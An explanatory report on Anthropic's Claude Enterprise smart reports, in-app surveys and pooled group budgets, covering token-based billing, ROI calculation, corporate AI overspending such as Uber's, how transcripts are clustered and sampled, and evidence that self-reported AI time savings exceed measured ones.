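# Anthropic's tools for measuring the return on Claude Enterprise spending

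## What did Anthropic launch, and why do companies want it?

Anthropic, an AI company, sells its assistant, Claude, to large organizations through a plan called Claude Enterprise. On 28 October 2026, it made three features of the plan generally available. Smart reports, which had been in beta testing since 10 September, describe what a team does with Claude and what that work costs. In-app surveys appear while employees are using Claude, and pooled group budgets give a team one monthly amount to share.

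All three features concern money. An Enterprise customer's bill depends mostly on how much work its employees give Claude, and in 2026 that amount grew so quickly that some companies overran their annual budgets. Executives who had urged their staff to use AI as much as possible began to ask what the company was getting for the money.

### The three features

To make a smart report, an administrator picks a team, a period of up to 28 days and the Claude products to cover. Claude then reads a sample of transcripts from the team's sessions, each a continuous piece of work with Claude, and sorts the sessions into workstreams, groups that appear to be the same kind of work. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026), the finished report lists the spending on each workstream, the documents or code it produced, and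 the most common obstacles, such as a missing connector (a link that lets Claude use another program or data source). The report also recommends repeated tasks to turn into skills, saved instructions that let Claude do a task the same way each time.

A survey is a short questionnaire that appears inside Claude as a card between tasks or after a reply. Administrators choose which groups receive it and for how long. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide*, a manual on controlling costs, suggests surveying a group that keeps reaching its spending limit to learn what its members use Claude for before changing the limit.

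With a pooled group budget, all members of a group draw on one monthly amount. Each member's individual spend limit, the most that person may spend in a month, still applies, which keeps one heavy user from using up the shared amount. An administrator can give everyone in a group the same individual limit, but that alone suits a team badly if two people use Claude all day and the rest hardly use it. Anthropic recommends pooled budgets for teams with a fixed budget and uneven use.

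Only Enterprise customers can use the features, and some of them cannot use all three. *Get started with smart reports*, an Anthropic help page from the beta period, excludes organizations from smart reports if they hold their own encryption keys, run Claude in a configuration for the US health-privacy law HIPAA, or run the model through their own cloud provider. Customers with their own encryption keys cannot use surveys either. These rules exclude some of the most heavily regulated buyers. In eligible organizations, an account owner must first switch smart reports on. Owners, administrators and anyone with permission to view usage statistics can then order one, and owners may let team leads run reports on their own groups. During the beta, each organization could run ten free reports a month.

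### How Claude Enterprise charges

The Enterprise plan includes everything in Team, Anthropic's plan for smaller groups, plus more security and compliance features. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, customers can buy it online on their own ("self-serve") or through the sales department ("sales-assisted").

Three products account for most of the work done in Claude Enterprise. Chat answers questions. Claude Code helps programmers by reading a software project's files, running tools and working through a problem over many steps. Claude Cowork does the same kind of multi-step work on other office tasks. Five days before the launch, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) that it had merged chat and Cowork into one interface for Enterprise customers, as it had done for individual subscribers in September. The merger is awkward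 for finance departments because an employee can now move from a cheap chat to an expensive task without opening a different product. Enterprise customers can also use Claude inside Microsoft 365, the Chrome browser and Slack, and that use goes on the same bill.

The bill has two parts, a seat fee and a charge for usage. The seat fee is a fixed price for each person with access to the products, and it includes no usage. Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* page lists it at $20 per seat per month, billed annually, with a minimum of 20 seats, so the smallest possible contract costs $4,800 a year before usage. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* describes usage-based billing, in which the company charges for every token at its standard API rates, the same rates software developers pay to build on Claude.

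Tokens are small units of text, often parts of words. Claude counts them both when it reads a request and when it writes an answer, according to *Managing spend*, a lesson from Anthropic's online academy. The count can be far larger than the visible exchange suggests. *Manage costs effectively*, Anthropic's documentation on Claude Code costs, gives a sample session with 5,300 tokens of output, 1,200 of fresh input, 50,000 that Claude stored in a cache for reuse, and 940,000 that it read back from that cache. The re-reading makes up about 94% of the total. The session cost only an estimated $0.55, but a user would have had little chance of guessing that figure from the answer on the screen.

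Agentic products, in which Claude takes many steps on its own, widen that gap. A chat exchange may need one request and one reply, while an agent reads files, calls tools, checks the results and tries again. Every step uses tokens, many of which the user doesn't see. Anthropic warns administrators that a single Cowork task or debugging session can use many times as many tokens as a chat, and that employees may not realize this.

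The choice of model also affects spending. Anthropic rates its models' token intensity from low, for the small model Haiku, to very high, for Fable, its most advanced generally available model. Users can also raise the "effort" setting, which makes Claude think longer and use more tokens. Anthropic says most people never change either setting, so the administrator's choice of defaults will determine much of the bill. The lesson describes an invented company whose engineers reach their spending limit. A review finds that most of the money went on the most capable model, which was writing routine summaries of code changes. The company makes a cheaper model the default, and the next month the same volume of work fits within the unchanged limit. Scheduled Cowork tasks can also add unexpected costs, because they use tokens at every run, whether or not anyone still reads the output.

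A customer can cap its spending at any figure by setting limits, which are optional. On a self-serve plan, the customer buys credits in advance and everyone draws on the same balance. When it reaches zero, Claude stops for the entire organization until someone buys more. A sales-assisted customer receives a monthly invoice afterwards, which has no maximum unless the customer has set limits. Choosing the right limit is hard because one that is too low stops people in the middle of useful work, while one that is too high doesn't control spending.

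Some customers don't face this problem yet because they have older contracts, under which Anthropic sold Standard and Premium seats for a flat monthly fee that included a usage allowance. Anthropic no longer offers these seats to new customers, and it moves existing customers to usage-based billing when their contracts renew. Finance departments that have budgeted by headcount for years will then have to forecast how much employees will use Claude.

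Anthropic publishes averages that companies can use to forecast spending: across enterprise deployments, Claude Code costs about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 per developer per month, which implies 12 to 19 active days a month. Nine in ten users stay below $30 a day. At those average rates, a company with 100 developers would pay $15,000 to $25,000 a month for usage and $2,000 in seat fees, so about 90% of its bill would vary with usage. The averages are a weak guide to any particular team's costs, which depend on the model, the size of the software project and how many copies of Claude a developer runs at once. Anthropic advises customers to measure a small pilot group before a wider rollout.

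### Return on investment

Knowing the cost is half of what an executive wants. Return on investment, or ROI, sets the benefit of a purchase against its cost:

ROI = (money value of the benefit − cost) ÷ cost

Suppose a team spends $4,000 on Claude in a month and saves 100 hours of work worth $60 an hour, or $6,000. Its ROI is ($6,000 − $4,000) ÷ $4,000 = 0.5, or 50%.

The $4,000 cost comes from a bill, but the 100 hours saved is an estimate. If the true saving was 50 hours, the benefit falls to $3,000 and the ROI to minus 25%.

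Anthropic's announcement of 28 October does not mention ROI where it discusses smart reports. It refers instead to the work a team gets done, what it costs, and how the findings can "inform investment planning". But Anthropic itself uses the term freely in its consumption guide, which has a section on working out the ROI of each skill and recommends surveys as a way of "filling in your ROI numbers". The customer calculates the ROI in a spreadsheet outside Claude and supplies the value of each task.

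*Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend*, Anthropic's earlier announcement of spending controls, quotes a customer whose chief financial officer is "asking for ROI." The customer does not want to slow down the people behind a record quarter, and says the CFO is not asking for that either.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Token prices were falling steeply during this period, so the trouble came from volume. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article on Uber, cites a Silicon Data index on which token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Using five and a half times the tokens at half the price raises spending to about 2.75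 times its earlier level. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

Companies' AI bills may not fall later either. The research firm Gartner forecasts that running a highly sophisticated model will cost AI companies 90% less in 2030 than in 2025 (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Gartner does not expect their customers to save as much, because agents need far more tokens for each task and the AI companies will keep part of the savings.

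The spending is easiest to see in software engineering. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, regularly publishes figures in *AI Engineering Trends*. The August 2026 edition covers 276,000 engineers at more than 1,300 companies and 99 million pull requests, the code changes that programmers submit for review. According to press accounts of Jellyfish's data, spending on AI coding tools had risen tenfold between January and October, to about 2% of the cost of engineering. Tools built on Anthropic's models accounted for nearly a third of pull requests.

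A chief financial officer could reasonably ignore a 2% share if it were stable, but it has risen tenfold. It was probably near 0.2% in January, and another tenfold rise would bring it to about 20%. The spending is also very uneven. Jellyfish found that the heaviest users consume about ten times as much as the median developer, and it put top users' AI spending at $813 a month, three to five times the average that Anthropic gives for Claude Code. In March 2026, Jellyfish saw for the first time a user whose tokens cost more in a month than a junior developer earns.

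It is less clear whether the heavy users are worth the expense. Jellyfish divided developers into ten groups by token use and found that heavier users completed more pull requests, but the increase levelled off toward the top groups. Jellyfish states that this is a correlation. Productive engineers may simply use more AI, and a count of pull requests does not measure the quality of the changes. Jellyfish also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product for managing token costs, though its spending figures come from usage records rather than opinion.

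Reports from inside companies are consistent with the trend. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter column on the software industry, cites an engineer at a large company and another at a very young start-up. Both described a staff meeting where leaders voiced concern about token spending, which had grown about tenfold in six months at each company. The column also draws on interviews with developers at 15 businesses. One of these, a software company with more than 10,000 employees, had set its internal coding tool to start on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and the tool did not save a developer's choice of a more expensive one. The interviewees are anonymous and the sample is small, so the column is better evidence of managers' concerns than of how common the tenfold rise was.

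Uber is the best-documented case of a company that went over its budget. Early in 2026 it encouraged employees to use AI tools, above all Claude Code, as much as they could, and it ranked them by use on internal leaderboards. The practice was common enough to have a name, "tokenmaxxing". In April Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the year's budget was already gone. According to Angelo, this was the budget for AI coding tools, spent in four months, but Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that Uber used up its IT budget in the first quarter. Angelo's account is narrower and more plausible, and it implies that Uber was spending at an average of three times the planned rate.

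A leaderboard of this kind rewards engineers for raising the cost side of the ROI formula. They can climb it by giving Claude longer tasks or running more agents, whether or not anything useful results. Uber's leaders had trouble finding the return. Andrew Macdonald, the company's president and chief operating officer, said on a podcast in May that he could not connect the rising use of Claude Code with better products for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said. He allowed that the company might be shipping more software, but he could not link the usage statistics to, for example, 25% more useful features. Without such a link, he said, the spending became harder to justify.

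Uber then made mostly engineering changes. Axios describes a router that sends each task to a suitable model, with small tasks going to cheaper ones, and a cap of 400,000 tokens on interactive sessions. Engineers can see a session's running cost as they work. Uber also extended its cache lifetime from five minutes to an hour, because people often left sessions idle for more than five minutes and Claude then had to reprocess the same material. By late August, 1,000 requests to the same model cost almost 34% less than at the April peak. Weekly requests to agents had grown 9.4 times since February, and total AI spending had been stable since April.

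That is a real achievement, but the overspending came to light in April, so a bill that has been "stable since April" has stayed high. Axios's headline about lower costs refers to the cost per request and per session. Uber has published no figures that address Macdonald's point. It reported in August that agents made more than 70% of its code-change submissions and ran over 30,000 tasks a day, but these figures also measure activity. Naga nonetheless declared that month that the "so-called tokenmaxxing era" was coming to an end.

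Angelo cites a report by The Verge that Microsoft went further, and in May began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licenses and moving its engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI. Microsoft owns GitHub, so cost may not have been the only motive. Anthropic risks cancellations when customers can see what they spend on Claude but not how they benefit from it.

The customers Anthropic quotes at the launch are at an earlier stage than Macdonald and want to know what their employees are doing with Claude. Keren Koshman, head of applied AI at the software company Monday, values a "grounded view" of use across the business, which helps her team decide what to work on next. Michele Bleser of the consultancy Slalom wants to find the most valuable uses and direct training toward them. Ran Yitzhaki, a software engineer at Wix, which makes tools for building websites, says that each report draws on tens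 of thousands of sessions and identifies common problems and repeated tasks. Although Anthropic chose these testimonials, none of the three puts a monetary value on what Claude has done for the company. The customer with the demanding chief financial officer did give a number, a 4% rise in revenue that the company had "tied" to Claude.

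## How does a smart report turn conversations into costs and findings?

An administrator who orders a smart report chooses the team, period, products and focus areas, and can add custom questions, such as which tasks employees give to the most expensive model. Anthropic explains that Claude sorts the sampled sessions by output type and workstream, attaches spending to each group, and writes up its findings. The administrator can preview how many sessions Claude will sample, and the report usually takes hours to produce, according to *Claude企業版開放團隊報告與共用預算，企業可追蹤AI工作與花費* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on Anthropic's help pages.

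Anthropic meters every token, so a team's total spending is recorded. A statement such as "30% of the money went to customer research" is an estimate, because it depends on which sessions Claude read and what it judged them to be about. Either can introduce errors that don't show in the finished charts.

### Limits on ordering

Anthropic gives each customer ten free reports a month. Queued and unfinished reports count toward the limit, but failed ones don't, and the count resets on the first day of each calendar month. A customer that needs more before then has to ask its account team. Each report covers at most 28 days, so following one team without gaps takes 13 reports a year. The yearly allowance of 120 is therefore enough for nine teams. A company with fifty departments must choose among them or order reports on larger groups.

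Some organizations, such as those with their own encryption keys, cannot use smart reports at all. Organizations with zero data retention for Claude Code, meaning Anthropic does not store the transcripts afterwards, get a partial report that covers only chat and Cowork. At a software company, this could leave out most of the spending, and every percentage in the report would then be a percentage of the remainder.

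### What the finished report contains

The first part shows the workstreams by number of sessions and by spending, side by side. The two rankings can differ a great deal. Suppose Claude has read 1,000 sessions from an invented marketing team, which cost $2,000 in all:

| Workstream | Sessions | Share of sessions | Spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | 500 | 50% | $200 | 10% |
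| Reports and slides | 300 | 30% | $600 | 30% |
| Competitor research | 100 | 10% | $900 | 45% |
| Everything else | 100 | 10% | $300 | 15% |

This team has the most Claude sessions for writing emails but spends the most on competitor research, which costs $9 a session compared with $0.40 for an email session. A cost table doesn't show whether the research is worth $9.

The next part groups the same sessions by what they produced, such as analysis, documentation, content drafts or code, and another part gives the average spending per session for each kind of output. A single expensive session can raise that average well above the typical cost. If 50 coding sessions cost $1 each and one costs $100, the average is $2.94. A finished product can also take more than one session. If an employee needs three $2 sessions to get a usable draft, the draft costs $6, but the chart would show $2.

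The help page says only that the task outcomes section shows what each session produced. InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026), a Ukrainian news item based on Mashable's coverage, reports that the outcomes include sessions that yielded no useful result and sessions that were personal or unrelated to work. Personal sessions count toward the totals and the cost, but an administrator cannot open them.

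The part on pain points sorts obstacles into categories. Anthropic's examples are a connector that nobody had set up, output that didn't match the request, waits for approval or sign-in, failed tools, and "rework loops", in which the same work goes back and forth. These need different responses. An administrator can probably fix a missing connector the same day. Output that doesn't match the request might come from vague instructions, an unsuitable model or a task that Claude does badly, and the administrator can't tell which from the category alone.

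The report's single list of recommendations can include tasks to turn into skills and rules to add to the team's code repository, the shared store of a software project's files. For instance, if engineers keep telling Claude to use the company's own testing tool, a rule in the repository could save them from repeating the instruction. Administrators can share any finding as an artifact, a document made in Claude, and save their questions and custom insights as templates for later reports. Those with billing permission can also raise an employee's spend limit from inside the report.

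Clicking on a workstream opens a list of its individual sessions in order of cost. Each entry shows the product, the date, the type of output and a one-paragraph summary, though sessions on restricted topics have no summaries. Administrators can filter the list by subcategory, and they can download the whole report as a web page in which these lists still work. The lists are the most useful safeguard in the design, because a manager who doubts that "competitor research" cost $900 can check whether the most expensive sessions under that heading belong there. But Claude also wrote the summaries, so if it misread a transcript, the summary will probably contain the same mistake and the session will seem to be in the right place.

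### Costs at list price

Smart reports show costs at list price, before any discount. If a report shows $10,000, a customer with a 20% discount has paid $8,000. When the same discount applies to all usage, the dollar amounts are too high but each workstream's share of the total is still correct. A discount on only some models would change the shares too, because workstreams differ in the models they use.

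Finance staff can find the actual amount in the separate analytics dashboard, which graphs both actual spending and list price, as Anthropic's *Usage analytics for Enterprise plans* explains. But for customers on the older seat-based contracts, the dashboard's spending figures cover only usage beyond the seats' included allowance. A smart report that prices whole sessions at list price could for them show costs for work that added nothing to the bill.

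### What a sample can tell

Suppose a team ran 8,000 sessions in four weeks, Claude read 1,000 of them, and 300 of those fell into one workstream. The estimated share is 30%. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share found and n the number of sessions read. Here it comes to 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000), or 2.8 percentage points. (It is slightly smaller, 2.7 points, after allowing for the fact that Claude read an eighth of all the sessions.) So the workstream accounts for 30% of sessions, give or take about 3 points, which is somewhere between 2,200 and 2,600 of the 8,000. That is good enough for most planning.

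Estimates for small workstreams are less precise. If 10 of the 1,000 sampled sessions concern contract reviews, the estimated share is 1%, but the true share could be between 0.4% and 1.6%. Rare tasks may not appear at all. A task that occurred in eight of the 8,000 sessions would be absent from about a third of such samples, and in those cases Claude could not recommend a skill for it.

The share of spending is less certain than the share of sessions because sessions vary so much in cost. Suppose 7,920 of the 8,000 sessions cost $1 each and the other 80, which are long agentic tasks, cost $100 each. Those 80 make up 1% of the sessions and about half of the spending. If 30% of each kind belong to our workstream, its true share of spending is also 30%. Claude's sample should then contain about ten of the $100 sessions, three from this workstream and seven from the rest.

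But a sample will often contain more or fewer than three $100 sessions from the workstream. If it contains one, and still seven from the rest, the estimated share of spending falls to 22%. If it contains six, the estimate rises to 39%. About a quarter of random samples would contain either one or none, or six or more. The margin of error for the spending share is roughly 13 points, more than four times the margin for the share of sessions, although Claude read the same transcripts for both. These prices are invented, but the pattern is realistic for a company where some employees ask short questions and others leave agents running for an afternoon.

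The metering data already contain the price of each session, so Claude could read all of the most expensive sessions and only a sample of the cheap ones. That would remove most of the uncertainty from sampling with little extra effort. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether smart reports do this, whether the sample is random, or how its size is set, and it doesn't publish any margins of error.

It is also unclear whether the spending shown for a workstream covers only the sampled sessions or is an estimate for all of the team's sessions. In the example above, the cost of the sampled sessions would be about an eighth of the estimate for all of them. A customer can check by adding up the spending on every workstream and comparing the sum with the analytics dashboard's list-price total for the same team and dates, provided that both cover the same products.

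LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, does publish this kind of information about Insights, a comparable feature that sorts the records of agents' work. By default, Insights summarizes up to 500 records from the last seven days, builds categories and subcategories from the summaries, and assigns new conversations to those categories as they arrive. A user who knows the sample size can work out that a 30% share of 500 randomly chosen records has a margin of error of 4 percentage points.

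The only public indication of a smart report's scale is a remark by Ran Yitzhaki of Wix about tens of thousands of sessions. If Claude read 20,000 randomly chosen sessions, the margin of error on a 30% share of sessions would be well under one point. The margin on the spending share would be only about 3 points, even with the uneven prices above. Yitzhaki may instead have meant the total number of sessions from which Claude drew a smaller sample.

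Anthropic hasn't said why it samples conversations, but cost is a likely reason. Clio, an earlier Anthropic tool, could process 100,000 short chats for an estimated $48.81 in 2024, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per chat. Agentic sessions are far longer. An example Claude Code session in Anthropic's cost documentation put 50,000 tokens into its cache, and reading thousands of transcripts of that length for a free report would be a significant expense.

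### How a language model sorts transcripts

A language model can identify requests for the same job even when they are worded differently, as when one employee asks Claude to "clean up this client list" and another asks it to "remove duplicates from the CRM export". Counting keywords would sort such transcripts badly. The harder problem is to turn thousands of the model's judgments into a short list of groups that nobody has defined beforehand.

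Anthropic has not published its method for smart reports, but it has published one for a similar problem. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The company has not said that smart reports use it, so Clio is included here as a documented example of how conversations can be sorted.

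Clio first extracts "facets" from each conversation, which are attributes such as the language, the number of turns or the task the user wants done. Ordinary code can count the turns, but a small Claude model reads the conversation to write a short summary of the task, with instructions to leave out private details. From then on, Clio works with the summaries.

A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text as a point in an abstract space. Texts with similar meanings get nearby points, so the two requests about client lists should be close together even though they share hardly any words.

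Clio then groups the points with k-means, an old and simple algorithm. An analyst picks the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centers among the points, assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between points and centers:

total = Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

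where xᵢ is the embedding of summary i and cᵢ is the center nearest to it.

K-means returns k groups whether or not the data contain k distinct kinds of work. Tamkin and colleagues found it surprisingly effective but noted that conversations form a continuum more than a set of separate clumps. The algorithm has to draw a boundary somewhere between "editing a sales presentation" and "analyzing sales figures for a presentation", and a slightly different boundary might work just as well.

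Finally, a larger Claude model reads sample summaries from each group and writes a title and description. Clio can produce thousands of groups, so the model also arranges them into a hierarchy from broad to narrow categories. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a last check removes descriptions that contain private information. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that introduced the system, states that Claude carries out all of these steps without human analysts.

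The paper's examples from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI, show how broad the titles can become at higher levels. One user wanted to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio put the request under technical guidance on language models, then under machine learning, and at the top under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Another user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and Clio put that conversation in a philosophy group and eventually under the same top-level title. Neither placement is exactly wrong, but the title is too broad for a finance department to use as a budget line.

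A smart report lets an administrator open a workstream and read about single sessions, whereas Clio's privacy rules prevent analysts who study usage patterns from seeing individual conversations.

### How often the sorting goes wrong

Anthropic has published no accuracy figures for smart reports, but the figures for Clio are good. In the main test, a model generated 19,476 artificial chats from a known list of categories, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Staff also checked the separate stages by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

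Half of the 200 summaries came from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as potentially harmful. For the 100 ordinary conversations, which are closer to office work, the summaries were 93% accurate. If summarizing and grouping errors are independent, about 90% of ordinary conversations would be both summarized and grouped correctly (0.93 × 0.97).

Smart reports may do better or worse than this. They can use much stronger models than those of 2024, which should help, but their material is harder. Each artificial chat began from a single topic. Tamkin and colleagues found that summaries of real conversations failed mainly when the conversations were long and covered several topics, because the model left out some of the user's requests. They also excluded business customers' data, so the tests covered none of the work that a smart report describes.

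Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of consumer conversations on Claude.ai spanned several topics as of May 2026. The system it describes assigns each conversation to only one group. If a smart report does the same, and an employee uses a $40 session to work on a budget and then a job advertisement, the report assigns the whole $40 to one of the two tasks. Such sessions are probably more frequent now that Anthropic has merged chat and Cowork, since employees no longer have to change products between tasks.

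The appendix also limits the accuracy figures to the topic of a conversation. Anthropic did not validate questions that ask Claude to judge how a model behaved or how a user felt, and it warns researchers against citing the figures to support such results. Two parts of a smart report, task outcomes and pain points, require judgments of this kind. It is fairly easy to tell that a session was about a sales forecast, but it is harder to tell whether the forecast was useful or whether the fourth revision was a rework loop or just careful editing, and sometimes only the employee knows.

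Anthropic notes that when a question requires Claude to find fault with every conversation, Claude will find something, however small, and the resulting groups will overstate how often things go wrong. The company advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable". It also found that its group titles tend to be too negative, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up under "overconfidence". The instructions behind those titles were partly meant to bring out safety problems, and smart reports may well have different ones. But administrators write their own custom questions, which can also presuppose a problem. For example, "What did the team waste money on?" assumes that every conversation involved waste. It is safer to ask, "Did this session use a more expensive model than the task needed: yes, no or unclear?"

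Even a modest error rate can distort the count of a rare problem. Suppose sign-in trouble holds up 2% of sessions, and Claude recognizes it in 90% of those but wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. The report would show sign-in trouble in 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of sessions, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of those sessions would be false alarms. Reading more transcripts would reduce sampling error, but it would not correct this overcount.

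A poorly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges, and these errors are hard to catch when nobody may read the conversations. Three outside research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, had this problem when they used Anthropic's system in 2026. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed all of Oxford's results for one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted them. An administrator writing a question for a smart report has less help than these specialists, who had weeks to prepare, although the session summaries allow some checking.

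Comparisons over time are the other weak point. Two runs of Anthropic Insights on the same data produce different groupings, and a difference in size between groups may be due to chance in the model's output. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended groups for finding out what each category contains. If smart reports create their workstreams from scratch each time, "competitor research" could shrink from 45% of spending in September to 35% in October with no change in the work. A saved template keeps the questions the same, but Anthropic doesn't say whether workstreams carry over from one report to the next. A customer could measure how much the results vary by ordering the same report twice for the same team and dates, which would use two of its ten free reports.

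### What customers use the reports for

Three of the customers that Anthropic chose to quote, Monday, Slalom and Wix, between them use the reports to set priorities, plan training and find repeated tasks. A fourth, the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte, is at an early stage. It told Anthropic that the reports inform its decisions about deployment and governance, and that first results are helping it identify effective workflows and "emerging skills".

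Monday, Slalom and Wix do not mention checking a report against the transcripts or measuring what happened after they followed a recommendation. This may not matter much for the uses they describe. If a report ranks a missing connector first when it should be third, setting it up is still useful. The same error would matter more if a company cut a team's budget because of it. Tamkin and colleagues advised treating Clio's results as leads to investigate, and validating them before basing decisions on them.

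## What do the employee surveys add, and how far can self-reports be trusted?

Claude writes a smart report from transcripts, which end when the session does. If an employee then spends an hour correcting Claude's draft, or throws it away, the transcript doesn't record it, but the company can ask about it in a survey.

An administrator chooses a survey's recipients, its dates and whether it appears in chat, Cowork or Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization*. Organizations with a HIPAA configuration cannot run surveys, but those that hold their own encryption keys can.

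The survey card never interrupts a running task. Each person sees a given survey once, and dismissing the card counts as declining the survey, so someone who closes it because a meeting is starting probably won't see it again.

The survey has four default questions, which the administrator can change. The first is about the most valuable thing the employee has done with Claude recently, and how they could tell that the outcome was better than it would have been without Claude. The second is about what Claude changed, "if anything", in the time that work took. The third is about a habit or setup that a teammate should copy, and the fourth is about what would "break or slow down first" if the team lost Claude.

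Employees tick options to answer the question about time and answer the other three in their own words. Anthropic says the whole survey takes about 90 seconds. Someone who types 40 words a minute and never stops to read or think could write 60 words in that time, about 20 for each written answer. An employee can name a task in 20 words but can hardly show that Claude improved it.

The default wording also favors success stories. Suppose an employee saved three hours on one task last week and lost 20 minutes on each of six others. Her net saving is one hour, but she will answer the first question with the task that saved three hours, and the time question is about that same task. None of the four questions asks where Claude wasted time, though an administrator can add one.

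Administrators see the response rate, the written answers and a bar chart of the options respondents ticked. They can also export a spreadsheet with one row per response. Each row includes the time, the respondent's email address and group, and the product in which they answered.

### What a transcript leaves out

Much of the missing work is checking and repair. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), a study based on interviews with system administrators, found that they did substantial unseen work to make AI output usable, which their employers did not count when judging productivity. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares developers' activity logs with their survey answers. The logs showed that AI users typed and deleted significantly more than non-users. In the survey, 82.3% said their productivity had risen, and 56.5% said they spent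 less time coding. Developers usually know whether the code they deleted was wasted effort or quick experimentation, which the logs can't show.

A survey can also show how employees used the time they saved. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the UK Department for Business and Trade interviewed staff who had tried Microsoft's office assistant for three months. Some had used the time for more strategic work, others for training or a lunchtime walk. All of these may be good for the employee, but a finance department would value them differently.

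Interviewees also gave reasons for not using the tool. Some worried that their material was too sensitive, and others had ethical concerns, particularly about the environmental impact of large models. Anthropic's surveys are poorly suited to collecting such reasons because the survey card appears only inside Claude. It might reach an employee who opens Claude twice a month, but not one who has stopped using it. The department sent its questionnaire to nearly every license holder, whether or not they had used the assistant, and a Claude customer would have to do the same by email.

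### Believed and measured savings

Self-reports are weakest on the number of hours saved, the figure a finance department most wants from a survey. The best-known evidence is now dated, since it concerns AI tools from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run by the AI evaluator METR. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

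The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Developers in this trial reported their own task times, and the researchers could check many of these against screen recordings. The developers could also predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged how their times compared with what they would have been without AI, and a survey question about time saved requires the same comparison.

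METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) reported results in February from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

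The true speedup was probably larger, because the tasks on which AI helps most were missing from the data. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some developers found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR called the data an unreliable signal and is redesigning the study.

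A participant in the first trial had also withheld important or daunting tasks from it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, he warned that citing the slowdown three months later would be a mistake. The 19% slowdown is certainly no guide to the models Claude Enterprise customers use now. The gap of nearly 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is still relevant, because newer models do not make it any easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI.

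Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. One explanation is that people use AI for unimportant tasks that it makes quick, such as building an interactive data dashboard that a researcher could have managed without.

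The difference is large in an ROI calculation. Suppose a team works 100 hours with Claude. If Claude made the team three times as fast, the same tasks would have taken 300 hours without it, so the team saved 200 hours. If the team's output was worth 1.4 times what it would have produced unaided in those 100 hours, the gain is equivalent to 40 hours of unaided work. At $60 an hour, the benefit is $12,000 by the first measure and $2,400 by the second. Anthropic's default question is about time, so the answers tend toward the larger figure.

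Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven of METR's respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

### Evidence from other work

Doctors also seem to overestimate the time they save. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii who tried software that drafts medical notes from conversations with patients. The number who reported at least eight hours a week of record-keeping outside clinic hours fell from 25 before the trial to six afterwards. The change was smaller in the record system's logs. Clinicians who used the software for most of their notes spent 13.6 minutes less per day on notes, and their after-hours work fell by 3.6 minutes a day, a statistically insignificant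 change.

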